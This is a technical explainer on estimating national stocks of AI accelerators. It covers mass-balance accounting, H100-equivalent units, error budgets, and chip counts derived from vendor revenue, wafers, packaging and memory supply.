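# Error budgets and mass balance in estimates of national AI chip stocks

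## What a national chip stock is and how it is balanced

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor package built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. A country's national stock is all the AI chips inside its borders on a given date, whoever owns them. A country depends heavily on that stock to do AI research and to run the resulting models widely. Nobody publishes the size of the stock, so analysts estimate it from company revenue, factory output, memory supply and trade records, and each method has its own errors.

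Analysts usually state the stock in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same rated computing speed. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the world total at roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.

The newsletter implies that about 12 million H100e had been sold by mid-2025. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that rated capacity grew 2.6-fold over the following year, which puts the mid-2026 total at about 31 million. Extending the quarterly sales gives the same total. The last quarter of 2025 added about 4 million H100e, and the next two quarters add about 11 million more if additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*.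 Both calculations use Epoch's own sales estimates, so their agreement checks the arithmetic but not the data.

### From wafer to data centre

Suppose Nvidia sells one B300, the model that made up most of its AI chip sales by late 2025, on 15 January 2026. The lags before the sale are Epoch AI's working assumptions, from the methodology of its AI Chip Components dataset.

The chip starts as two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, makes them on a 12-inch wafer. It finishes the wafer in early November 2025, about ten weeks before the sale (Epoch's range is 8 to 14). The public evidence of this step is TSMC's quarterly wafer revenue, split by process generation. An analyst can estimate the number of wafers by dividing that revenue by an assumed price per wafer.

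After one to four weeks of testing and cutting, the dies go into packaging. TSMC's CoWoS process joins them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips mounted beside the logic die so that data reaches it quickly. Packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale, around 20 November. There is less evidence for this stage. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so analysts use industry reports of year-end capacity in wafers per month. SK Hynix and Micron, two of the main memory makers, disclose some of their HBM revenue, though not consistently.

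Before it is sold, a chip is inventory on Nvidia's balance sheet, first as work in process and then as finished goods. In January 2026, Nvidia held $8.8 billion in each of these two categories and $3.8 billion in raw materials. Accounting rules value inventory at production cost, so dividing these sums by a selling price undercounts the chips. For a B200, the undercount is roughly fivefold, based on the cost and price figures in the methodology of Epoch AI's sales database.

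A chip enters Nvidia's quarterly revenue when it is sold, but it may still be far from its user. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble many of the servers, and a server may cross several borders before it reaches a data centre. Customs authorities on both sides record each crossing, and their records do not always match. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Once the chip is running, the main evidence of it is electricity use. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch converts to about 1.7 million H100e by assuming a mix of chips.

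| Stage | Date for the example chip | Public evidence | Evidence comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer finished | Early November 2025 | TSMC revenue by process generation | Dollars |
| Packaging with memory begins | About 20 November 2025 | Reports of packaging capacity; memory makers' revenue | Wafers per month; dollars |
| Finished but unsold | January 2026 | Nvidia's balance sheet | Dollars, at cost |
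| Sold | 15 January 2026 | Nvidia's revenue | Dollars |
| Shipped in a server | Early 2026 | Customs records | Mostly dollars |
| Running | About April 2026, if installation takes a quarter | Operators' disclosures; surveys of clusters | Megawatts; partial counts |

Hardly any of these figures are chip counts. To get a chip count, an analyst has to divide by another quantity, such as a price, a production cost, a number of dies per wafer or a wattage, and that quantity is itself an estimate.

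The same chip can also be dated to different years in different records. The example chip belongs to 2025 in TSMC's accounts and to 2026 in a calendar count of sales. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January, so the sale falls in the last days of its fiscal 2026, in a quarter that spans two calendar years. Epoch converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming that sales are spread evenly over the days of each fiscal quarter, which is slightly wrong whenever sales are rising.

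The lag matters mainly because additions that grow 2.5-fold a year grow by about 19 per cent in ten weeks. An analyst who compared finished dies with chips sold in the same quarter, without allowing for the lag, would find about 19 per cent more computing power in the dies and might mistake the surplus for a hidden stockpile. For a new product, the mismatch is total at first. Nvidia had started shipping its Rubin chips by autumn 2026 but, as Epoch AI notes, it had recognised no Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July.

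### The mass balance

Chips do not appear from nowhere, and they leave a country only by crossing its border or going out of service. For any period, then,

$$S_1 = S_0 + P + M - X - R$$

where

- $S_0$ is the opening stock, the chips in the country on the first day;
- $P$ is domestic production, the accelerators that factories in the country complete during the period;
- $M$ is imports, which include chips already mounted in servers and chips that smugglers bring in;
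- $X$ is exports, which include chips that arrived earlier and move on;
- $R$ is retirements, the chips that fail or that owners scrap;
- $S_1$ is the closing stock.

This identity, the mass balance, holds exactly for the true quantities but seldom for estimates, because the estimates of the five inputs and the closing stock come from different evidence. When the estimates don't balance, at least one is wrong or a flow is missing.

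One period's closing stock is the next one's opening stock, so an error carries forward, but it shrinks as a share of the total as the stock grows. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the world totals, begins in 2022 for Nvidia and later for other designers. Epoch AI argues in the documentation that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. An analyst can therefore start from zero in 2022 and add up the flows without missing much of the stock. Growth also makes retirements matter little, because most chips are younger than the three to six years that analysts commonly assume as a working life.

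The equation also depends on where the border is drawn, which can be ambiguous. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to the mainland. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, so they count as about 600,000 H100e. If China holds about a tenth of a world total of 31 million H100e, the Hong Kong chips would equal about a fifth of its stock. They have already entered $M$ if "China" means the state, which includes Hong Kong, but not if it means the mainland's customs territory.

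### What to count, where and when

An estimate of a national chip stock is ambiguous until the analyst makes a few choices, and published figures that seem to conflict often differ only in those choices.

An estimate first has to specify which stage it counts, because the totals for chips made, sold and installed differ. Epoch estimates in its newsletter that, of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation lags sales by one quarter, and about 12 million if it lags by two. The cloud company CoreWeave described an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and of weeks by the end of that year, so the shorter lag looks more plausible, although Nvidia may book a sale to a server maker well before any cloud company takes delivery. Chips made exceed chips sold by the vendors' unsold stock. Nvidia had roughly 700,000 unsold H200s at the end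 of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch cites. Chips delivered is the better basis for measuring what a country could do at short notice, since uninstalled chips can be running within months. *AI Chip Sales* aims to count chips delivered.

The next choice is between location, ownership and use, and China shows how much depends on it:

| Basis | China's share of world AI compute | Date or period | What the figure covers |
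|---|---|---|---|
| Location, from a survey of clusters | 15% | May 2025 | Clusters that the survey identified |
| Location, from customs and production data | About 10% | Since 2022 | Chips that ended up in China, including those made there |
| Ownership | Just over 5% | End of 2025 | Chips sold to Chinese companies, without smuggled ones |

The 15 per cent comes from Epoch AI's survey of GPU clusters. It is the weakest guide to the stock of the three because it covers only clusters that researchers could find. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who use Epoch's data on these clusters, treat the Chinese entries as lower bounds. The 10 per cent comes from Epoch's newer database of chip imports, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* specifies that it includes domestic output. The ownership figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips but acknowledges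 that their number may be significant. This figure also assigns chips to the country where the buyer has its headquarters, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the buyer may build its data centres in another country.

A count of chips by use can differ from a count by ownership or location. Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they train on, as Epoch AI notes, and a company can rent computing power from a data centre abroad without taking delivery of a chip. Use is the hardest basis to measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind uses between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100e. The range is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and everything else.

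A mass balance works best when a national stock is defined by where the chips are. Moving a chip between countries usually leaves a record, but its ownership can change without it moving, and a cloud customer can start and stop using it within an hour.

A stock figure is also close to useless without a cut-off date, because a stock that grows 2.6-fold a year grows by about 8 per cent a month. In January 2026 The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total above 15 million H100 equivalents. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* took 17.1 million from Stanford University's AI Index 2026, and Epoch's May newsletter gave 20 million. The January figure probably covers sales up to about October 2025, the end of the last quarter for which Nvidia revenue was then available. If so, it agrees well with the newsletter's 16 million for the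 third quarter.

### The unit and its own error

The last choice is between counting chips and counting H100e. Chips are what a customs officer or an inspector can see, but a total that adds old chips to new ones one for one tells little about computing power. Epoch converts each model by its peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits):

$$\text{H100e} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{rated speed of the chip}}{\text{rated speed of the H100}}$$

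Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rating, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e.

Chip counts can mislead if the unit is unclear. When Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said 6 million Blackwell GPUs had shipped by October 2025, he was counting dies. Each package holds two dies, so the number of accelerators was 3 million.

Performance ratings add a further error. Published 16-bit ratings of Huawei's Ascend 910B run from 280 to 400 trillion operations a second. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion in the same format, so one 910B equals between 0.28 and 0.40 H100e. An exact count of 100,000 of these chips would therefore convert to anywhere from 28,000 to 40,000 H100e. More careful counting will not narrow that range, and the error does not average out over many chips, because a wrong rating shifts the estimate for every 910B in the country in the same direction.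 Keeping unit counts by model alongside the H100e total makes it possible to recalculate the total when a rating is corrected.

Rated speed is a specification on paper, and the choice of measure can change a total considerably. In Li's figures, 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold in one year while capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, because that work also depends on memory and on the links between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that by this measure one GB300 (a B300 in Nvidia's own server design) does the work of eight H200s. But this measure is also a model, and in a test with the AI model Kimi K3 the GB300 reached only about half the calculated throughput. H100e remains the common unit because the ratings are public and the sum is simple, though two countries with equal stocks in H100e may differ a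 good deal in what they can run.

### Stating the error

The standard deviation of an estimate describes the typical size of its error, and is calculated as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If errors follow the normal distribution (a bell curve), the true value lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre 90% of the time. The 90% interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, is therefore about 3.29 standard deviations wide.

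In *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound of most 90% intervals is about twice the lower bound. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.21 on a logarithmic scale (ln 2 divided by 3.29), so an error of about 21 per cent is ordinary in an estimate for one chip model in one quarter.

An error budget is a table that lists each uncertain input, the size of its error, and its share of the total uncertainty. The example below uses invented numbers for an imaginary country over one year, and it assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed.

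| Input | Estimate (H100e) | Standard deviation | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 54% |
| Domestic production | +300,000 | 90,000 | 20% |
| Imports | +500,000 | 100,000 | 24% |
| Exports | −50,000 | 10,000 | under 1% |
| Retirements | −50,000 | 30,000 | 2% |
| **Closing stock** | **1,700,000** | **204,000** | **100%** |

Independent errors partly cancel, so their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add. The square root of the sum gives a combined standard deviation of 204,000 H100e, whereas adding the standard deviations directly would have given 380,000. The 90% interval runs from 1.36 million to 2.04 million H100e.

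The last column shows which errors are most worth reducing. If exports were known exactly, the total error would still be 204,000 to the nearest thousand. Halving the error in the opening stock would reduce it to 157,000. In a real budget, every line breaks down further. Epoch AI names three steps at which uncertainty enters its component estimates: the number of chips sold, the parts that go into each chip, and the conversion of inventory from dollars to units.

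### The analyst and the inspector

Two kinds of people might draw up such a balance, and they start with different information. An outside analyst has only open sources (company accounts, trade statistics, press reports and other analysts' guesses). The analyst has not been given a total to check, and produces an estimate with an uncertainty interval.

An inspector works under an agreement in which a state declares its stock and gives some access to the records behind the declaration, such as invoices, factory logs or the serial numbers in a server hall. The inspector's task is to test the declared number, and above all to find out whether the state has an undeclared stock, meaning chips that it holds but leaves out of its declaration. In the invented example, the analyst could not reject any declaration between 1.36 and 2.04 million H100e from that interval alone. An inspector could ask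 for the import records and, if they are complete and genuine, reduce a 20 per cent error in one line of the budget to a much smaller one.

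## Counting chips from vendor revenue

Listed companies have to publish their revenue every quarter, so revenue is often where an outside analyst begins. Epoch AI uses it to estimate sales of Nvidia and AMD chips and, through a longer calculation, of Google's TPUs. The analyst takes the vendor's revenue, keeps the part that comes from AI hardware, splits that part among chip models, and divides each share by the model's average price:

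$$N_i = \frac{R \times h \times m_i}{p_i}$$

where

- $N_i$ is the number of chips of model $i$ sold in the quarter;
- $R$ is the vendor's revenue from computing products;
- $h$ is the share of $R$ that comes from hardware, as opposed to software and cloud services;
- $m_i$ is the share of hardware revenue that comes from model $i$;
- $p_i$ is the average revenue the vendor receives per chip of that model.

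Adding up $N_i$ over all models gives the number of chips sold.

### One Nvidia quarter

The formula uses only Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing products, which was $60.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 April 2026. It excludes the $14.8 billion from networking (the cables and switches that connect chips).

The illustrative calculation below assumes that 97 per cent of compute revenue came from hardware. Of that hardware revenue, it assumes 80 per cent came from B300s, 15 per cent from B200s, and 5 per cent from the older H100s and H200s together. The prices are Epoch's ranges for 2025, carried forward.

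The product split is partly a guess. Nvidia calls the H100 and H200 generation Hopper and the B200 and B300 generation Blackwell. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia earned about $2 billion from Hopper chips, according to VectorShift, a site that summarises earnings calls. That was about 5 per cent of the $43.0 billion compute revenue given in Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. The B300 made up two-thirds of Blackwell sales in the same quarter. Its share had probably risen by April, since Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27* describes B300 deployments as still accelerating in the following quarter.

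| Chip | Revenue | Low, middle and high price | Chips at low price | Chips at middle price | Chips at high price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $46.9bn | $38,000; $43,000; $49,000 | 1.23m | 1.09m | 0.96m |
| B200 | $8.8bn | $33,000; $37,000; $42,000 | 0.27m | 0.24m | 0.21m |
| H100 and H200 | $2.9bn | $22,000; $26,000; $30,000 | 0.13m | 0.11m | 0.10m |
| **Total** | **$58.6bn** | | **1.63m** | **1.44m** | **1.26m** |

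(Columns may not add exactly because of rounding.)

The middle estimate is 1.44 million chips. The estimates in the outer columns are about 13 per cent higher and 12 per cent lower, and apply if all three prices are wrong in the same direction.

### How wide each input is

| Input | Where it comes from | Range | Effect on the total in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute revenue | Nvidia's results | $60.4bn, rounded to $0.1bn | Under 0.1% |
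| Hardware share | Epoch's estimate | 95–99% | About 2% either way |
| Product mix | Comments on earnings calls | B300 at 63–80% of revenue | Up to 3% |
| Price | Press reports and analysts | As in the table above | 12–13% either way |

The hardware share of Nvidia's compute revenue has a narrow range because the cloud rental and AI software also counted in that revenue are small. In 2024 they earned about $2 billion out of roughly $100 billion.

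Nvidia doesn't regularly break its sales down by chip, so the mix has to come from remarks by its executives. Some are precise, such as that Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and "nearly 70%" of data-centre compute revenue in the next quarter. Others are misleading. Nvidia described the move from Hopper to Blackwell as nearly complete in April 2025, yet Hopper sales rose in the following quarter. Nvidia never separated H200 sales from H100 sales, so Epoch counts the two chips together.

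In the worked quarter, the mix of B200s and B300s hardly affects the total because the two chips cost similar amounts, but it affects the count of each model far more. If the B300's share of revenue were 63 per cent, as it would be if the B300 made up two-thirds of Blackwell sales, the number of B200s would double to about half a million.

The chip mix also matters more when chip prices are far apart. The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. At Epoch AI's middle price for 2024 of about $12,200, a billion dollars buys about 82,000 H20s. Epoch AI rates each at 0.15 H100 equivalents (H100e), or about 12,000 H100e in total. The same billion buys about 35,000 H100s at $28,200 each. An analyst who mistakenly assigned that billion to the H20 would therefore count 47,000 chips too many and 23,000 H100e too few. This would be a serious error in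 an estimate of China's stock, because the H20 was one of the main chips China imported.

Price is the least certain input because large buyers negotiate privately. For the H100 in 2024, CNBC reported analysts' estimates of $25,000 to $40,000, while the research firm SemiAnalysis gave $20,000 to $23,000 after a price cut. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had earned $100 billion from 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China, an average of $25,000 each, though both totals look rounded. Epoch chose a range of $25,000 to $32,000, above the lowest reports, partly because the H200 has more memory, which may add about $4,000 to the price, and partly because some of Nvidia's revenue comes from whole servers.

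Epoch's published intervals can be used to estimate how much of the error comes from price. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch estimates 791,000 H100s and H200s, with a 90 per cent interval from 676,000 to 930,000, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9.7 per cent. The price range alone gives a standard deviation of 7.5 per cent, which accounts for about 60 per cent of the variance. The hardware share contributes about 2 per cent of the variance, so most of the remaining 38 per cent must come from the mix. This illustrative breakdown assumes that the errors are independent and normal on a logarithmic scale.

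### The server premium

Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers, whose price also covers ordinary processors, power supplies and other parts. The server premium is the amount by which a server's price exceeds the price of its GPUs. In 2023 SemiAnalysis put the eight GPUs in an H100 server at $195,000 and the whole server at about $270,000, a premium of 38 per cent. Dividing server revenue by the price of a bare chip would therefore overcount the chips by 38 per cent.

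The error across all of Nvidia's revenue is much smaller, because other firms assemble most of the servers. One 2023 article that Epoch AI cites attributed about 20 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to servers that Nvidia packaged itself. At a 38 per cent premium, parts other than GPUs would account for 5 to 6 per cent of data-centre revenue, and Nvidia books some of that as networking. Epoch uses price ranges wide enough to cover the premium instead of subtracting a fixed amount, which is reasonable given how little evidence there is on who assembles the servers.

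The price per GPU is harder to estimate for Blackwell, because Nvidia's customers mostly buy it in racks of 72 GPUs. SemiAnalysis estimated $3.2 million to $3.5 million for a rack of B200s, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Part of each sum goes to networking. Epoch uses networking's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at the time, 18 per cent, as a rough upper limit on its share of a rack's price. Subtracting the full 18 per cent lowers the SemiAnalysis range to $36,000 to $40,000 per GPU. Epoch settled on $33,000 to $42,000, and describes the final widening of the range as "somewhat unprincipled".

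For the B300, Epoch adds 10 to 20 per cent, mainly because the chip carries about 100 gigabytes more memory. Apple reportedly paid $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU, which is above the resulting range, but it was buying whole racks and was not among the largest customers.

### The newest quarters

Nvidia's latest results are harder to convert into chip counts. The company now divides data-centre revenue by type of customer, separating the largest cloud and internet companies from everyone else, so an analyst may have to estimate compute revenue. In the quarter to July 2026, data-centre revenue was $89.0 billion. Networking revenue grew by 18 per cent on the previous quarter, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), which implies about $17.5 billion of networking and $71.5 billion of compute. In the quarter to October 2026, data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, of which about $86 billion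 was compute if it kept its 80 per cent share.

The October quarter was also the first with sales of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. The Rubin platform brought in nearly $20 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Rubin does not yet have a price record like the H100's. If all $20 billion paid for GPUs and their parts, an assumed average price of $50,000 per chip would mean 400,000 chips, and an assumed average of $80,000 would mean 250,000. Nvidia has put its potential revenue per gigawatt of data centre at $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Rubin, but these figures also cover networking and other processors, so they do not give a price per chip.

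The established price ranges will soon be out of date too. Memory has become much more expensive, and Nvidia expects its price increases to take effect in the first quarter of its fiscal 2028, which begins early in 2027. If prices rose by 10 per cent and an analyst still used the old ones, the count would be 10 per cent too high.

The hardware share may also need revising. Nvidia has started selling its Vera general-purpose server processors on their own, which brings in hardware revenue without an AI accelerator. In some deals with smaller cloud companies, Nvidia will also collect a share of the rent on chips it has already sold, which it says could reach billions of dollars over the medium to long term. If Epoch's formula treated all this income as chip sales, it would overcount chips. Quarters also vary in length. Tom's Hardware notes that the quarter to January 2027 has an extra week,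 which would raise sales by about 8 per cent at an unchanged weekly rate.

### The longer chain for Google's TPU

Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs and buys the finished chips from Broadcom, which does the physical design and orders production from TSMC. Neither company publishes the number of chips or their price. Epoch AI therefore has to estimate both what Google spends and what it pays per chip:

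$$N = \frac{B \times x \times g}{c/(1-\mu)}$$

Here $B$ is Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors, $x$ is the share of that revenue from custom chips, and $g$ is Google's share of the custom chips. In the denominator, $c$ is the production cost of one TPU and $\mu$ is Broadcom's gross margin, the fraction of the price left after production costs. If Broadcom spends $1,000 producing a chip and earns a 60 per cent margin, Google pays $2,500.

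Broadcom's AI revenue was $12.2 billion in its fiscal 2024. Its executives said that custom chips were about 65 to 70 per cent of this, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. The main customers were Google and Meta. Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

Epoch had less evidence for 2025. Broadcom's AI revenue rose to $20 billion, of which $13 billion came from custom chips if their share was 65 per cent. Analysts put Google's part of that at about 90 per cent, or $12 billion. As a check, Epoch raised the 2024 figure by 75 per cent, the growth in Google's capital spending, and got $12 billion to $13 billion. The agreement is mildly reassuring, although much of Google's capital spending goes on things other than TPUs.

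Epoch calculates the production cost from a bill of materials, a list of a product's parts with the cost of each. It adds up the costs of the logic die, the high-bandwidth memory, the packaging, and auxiliary items such as the circuit board and testing. For the TPU v5e, a small chip for running models, the total is between $950 and $1,400.

The margin is disputed. In early 2024 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that custom chips could earn margins similar to Broadcom's overall margin, then around 75 per cent. The company later indicated that they earned less, and the bank UBS estimated 55 per cent. In 2026 Tan rejected a suggestion of 45 to 50 per cent. Epoch uses about 60 per cent, with a range of 50 to 65. This uncertainty has a large effect because the formula divides by $1-\mu$. Raising the margin from 50 to 65 per cent increases the implied price by 43 per cent and cuts the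 chip count by 30 per cent.

The next table illustrates how the error grows for the v5e. It treats Epoch's ranges as 90% intervals with independent errors on a logarithmic scale. The last row instead takes the total width directly from Epoch's published interval for the third quarter of 2024.

| Step added | Range | Standard deviation so far |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's AI revenue | $12.2bn, as reported | Close to 0 |
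| Google's spending on custom chips | $7bn–7.5bn | 2% |
| Production cost | $950–1,400 | 12% |
| Broadcom's margin | 50–65% | 16% |
| Product mix in the quarter | 216,000–535,000 chips | 28% |

Each step multiplies or divides by another uncertain number, so if the errors are independent, each extra step widens the interval. The Nvidia estimate avoids two of these steps because analysts and customers report the price of an H100 directly.

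Product mix adds the most uncertainty in this example. Within each class, Broadcom's production tends to switch quickly from one TPU version to the next, so an error of a few weeks in the assumed switch date can assign a large part of a quarter's revenue to the wrong version. Google publishes little about these dates, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts. The newer v6e was just entering production in the third quarter of 2024, and Epoch gives it an interval of 16,000 to 72,000 chips.

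Analysts also disagree about the price of the latest version, the TPU v7. Epoch's median is $12,000. The Information reported the same figure and another analyst estimated $13,000, but a research firm whose prices for three older versions had closely matched Epoch's estimated $8,000. If that firm is right, Google gets 50 per cent more v7s for its money than Epoch's median implies.

### When a company reports units

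Epoch uses the same kind of revenue model for AMD as for Nvidia, and its estimates are much less precise for minor products. The interval for AMD's main AI chip, the MI300X, ran from about 75,000 to 119,000 in the third quarter of 2024. The interval for a related chip, the MI300A, ran from 1,100 to 6,400 in the first quarter. An error of a few percentage points in the product mix barely changes the estimate for the main product but can multiply the estimate for a small one or reduce it to zero.

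The total number of chips is easier to establish for the Chinese designer Cambricon, because its 2025 annual report disclosed how many units it produced and sold across all its product lines. Epoch AI still uses a revenue model to divide the total among products, but the product estimates have to add up to that total.

A unit count removes a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a company earns $1 billion from two chips priced at $5,000 and $15,000. Based on revenue alone, it could have sold anywhere from about 67,000 chips (all expensive) to 200,000 (all cheap). If it also reports selling 100,000 units, the only split that fits both figures is 50,000 of each. Real prices are uncertain, so the split is too, but the total is still known. The difference between units produced and units sold also gives the change in unsold stock, which a revenue model can't provide.

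### What revenue leaves out

A revenue model misses unsold inventory. Nvidia's inventory, including materials and unfinished chips, grew by about half to $32 billion between January and July 2026, as the company prepared to launch Rubin.

Vendor revenue can also miss chips that a company makes for its own use. Amazon designs its Trainium chips and installs them in its own data centres, so it records no sale when it takes delivery. Google's TPUs show up in Broadcom's accounts, but the outside firms that help design Trainium earn much less from it than Broadcom does from TPUs, so their revenue is a weaker guide. Epoch AI relies mainly on a total that Amazon disclosed, and has less confidence in its Trainium figures than in its figures for any other designer's chips.

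Some sellers publish no accounts that an analyst could use. The most important of these for an estimate of China's stock is Huawei. Epoch combines other analysts' volume estimates for Huawei instead of building a revenue model.

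## Counting chips from wafers, packaging and memory

Some chips never appear in a vendor's revenue, but nobody can build an accelerator without silicon and packaging, and nearly every leading design also needs high-bandwidth memory. An analyst who knows how much of a component the industry produced, and how much of it one chip takes, can work out how many chips the industry could have made. Each component has its own formula:

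$$N = \frac{W \times d \times y_d \times y_p}{k} \qquad\qquad N = C \times q \times y_p \qquad\qquad N = \frac{H \times y_p}{g}$$

where

- $N$ is the number of finished chips;
- $W$ is the number of logic wafers, $d$ the number of dies that fit on one, and $k$ the number of dies in each chip;
- $y_d$ is the die yield, the fraction of dies that pass testing;
- $C$ is the number of packaging wafers and $q$ the number of packages that fit on one;
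- $H$ is the memory supplied and $g$ the memory in each chip, both in gigabytes;
- $y_p$ is the packaging yield, the fraction of packages that work.

Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package takes its dies and memory with it.

Epoch AI applies the formulas in reverse, calculating the components needed for its estimated chip sales and comparing the result with the total supply. Its *AI chip components documentation* covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon through 2025, so the 2026 figures below come from newer reports.

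### From wafer to working dies

The H100 has a single logic die of about 814 mm². A common approximation for the number of dies on a round wafer is

$$d \approx \frac{\pi D^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi D}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

where $D$ is the wafer's diameter and $A$ the area of the die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer this gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 candidate dies. Leaving a 3 mm unusable rim, as Epoch does, lowers the number to about 60.

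Epoch AI puts die yield on advanced processes at 50 to 85 per cent, with lower yields for larger dies. A wafer with 63 candidate H100 dies gives about 32 to 53 good ones. With a packaging yield of 97 per cent, 1,000 wafers are enough for between 31,000 and 52,000 H100s. They are enough for half as many B300s, if the B300's two dies are each about the same size as the H100's.

Engineers often estimate die yield from defect density, the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre of wafer. In the simplest model, flaws fall at random and a single one ruins a die. The yield is then the probability that a die has no flaws:

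$$y_d = e^{-A D_0}$$

where $D_0$ is the defect density and $A$ is now in square centimetres. The table gives illustrative yields for a small die, about the size of a phone processor, and for the H100's die.

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 100 mm² die | Yield of an 814 mm² die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |
| 0.085 | 92% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 44% |

A small die yields well at any of these densities, but the H100's yield falls by nearly half between the first row and the last. If an analyst takes a defect density from reports about phone chips, a small error in that density can therefore cause a large error in the estimated number of accelerators.

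Real flaws also tend to cluster. Several flaws on one die do no more damage than one, so clustering leaves more of the other dies intact. A widely used correction is

$$y_d = \left(1 + \frac{A D_0}{\alpha}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ means tighter clusters. With 0.10 defects per cm² and $\alpha = 2$, the H100's yield is 51 per cent instead of 44.

Both models also assume that a flawed die can't be sold, but an H100 die with a few faulty processing blocks can be. The full design has 144 blocks, and Nvidia sells its main version with 132 of them switched on. If, for illustration, the blocks with spares cover 60 per cent of the die, only a flaw in the other 40 per cent makes it unsaleable (the chance of more than 12 bad blocks is negligible). At 0.10 defects per cm², the simple model's yield then rises from 44 to 72 per cent, and the wafer gives about 45 saleable dies instead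 of 28.

Nvidia can also use weaker dies in slower products. The H20, its slower chip for China, uses the same die design as the H100 with many more blocks switched off. One good die can therefore count as either 1 or 0.15 H100e for the same wafer count.

Published conversions differ by more than yield alone can explain. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from SemiAnalysis, estimates that TSMC could make about 0.7 million Nvidia Rubin GPUs from a quarter of the 437,000 wafers it had planned for smartphones in 2026 on its 3-nanometre process, which Rubin also uses. That is 6 or 7 GPUs per wafer, whereas the formula gives about 21 for a chip with two H100-sized dies and a 70 per cent yield. The estimate may also count the wafers needed for the processors and network chips that accompany each Rubin GPU and use the same process. If so, an analyst who took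 it as a count of GPU dies alone would be off by a factor of about three.

### Packages per wafer and memory per chip

The logic dies and memory stacks in a CoWoS package sit on a base called an interposer, and TSMC makes many interposers on each packaging wafer. Epoch AI estimates an interposer's area by adding the areas of its logic dies and memory stacks, at 11 by 11 mm per stack, and works out how many interposers fit on a 300 mm wafer.

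The next table illustrates that calculation. It assumes square interposers, straight saw cuts, a 3 mm unusable rim and about 10% extra area for gaps. The H100 has six memory positions and the B300 has eight. The largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is about 858 mm², and the last row uses five times that area. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said this size was already in volume production.

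| Package | Interposer area | Packages per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 1,680 mm² | 29 |
| B300 | about 2,830 mm² | 16 |
| Five exposure fields | about 4,290 mm² | 12 |

A count of packaging wafers is thus of little use without a list of the products on them. If TSMC doubled its packaging wafers while moving entirely from H100s to the largest size, it would make about 17 per cent fewer packages. A forecast by the research firm DIGITIMES also suggests fewer packages per wafer. 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports that DIGITIMES expects 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8 per cent of them and its customers needing 2.165 million CoWoS wafers. That is about 10 accelerators per wafer, or slightly more if some of the wafers carry server processors.

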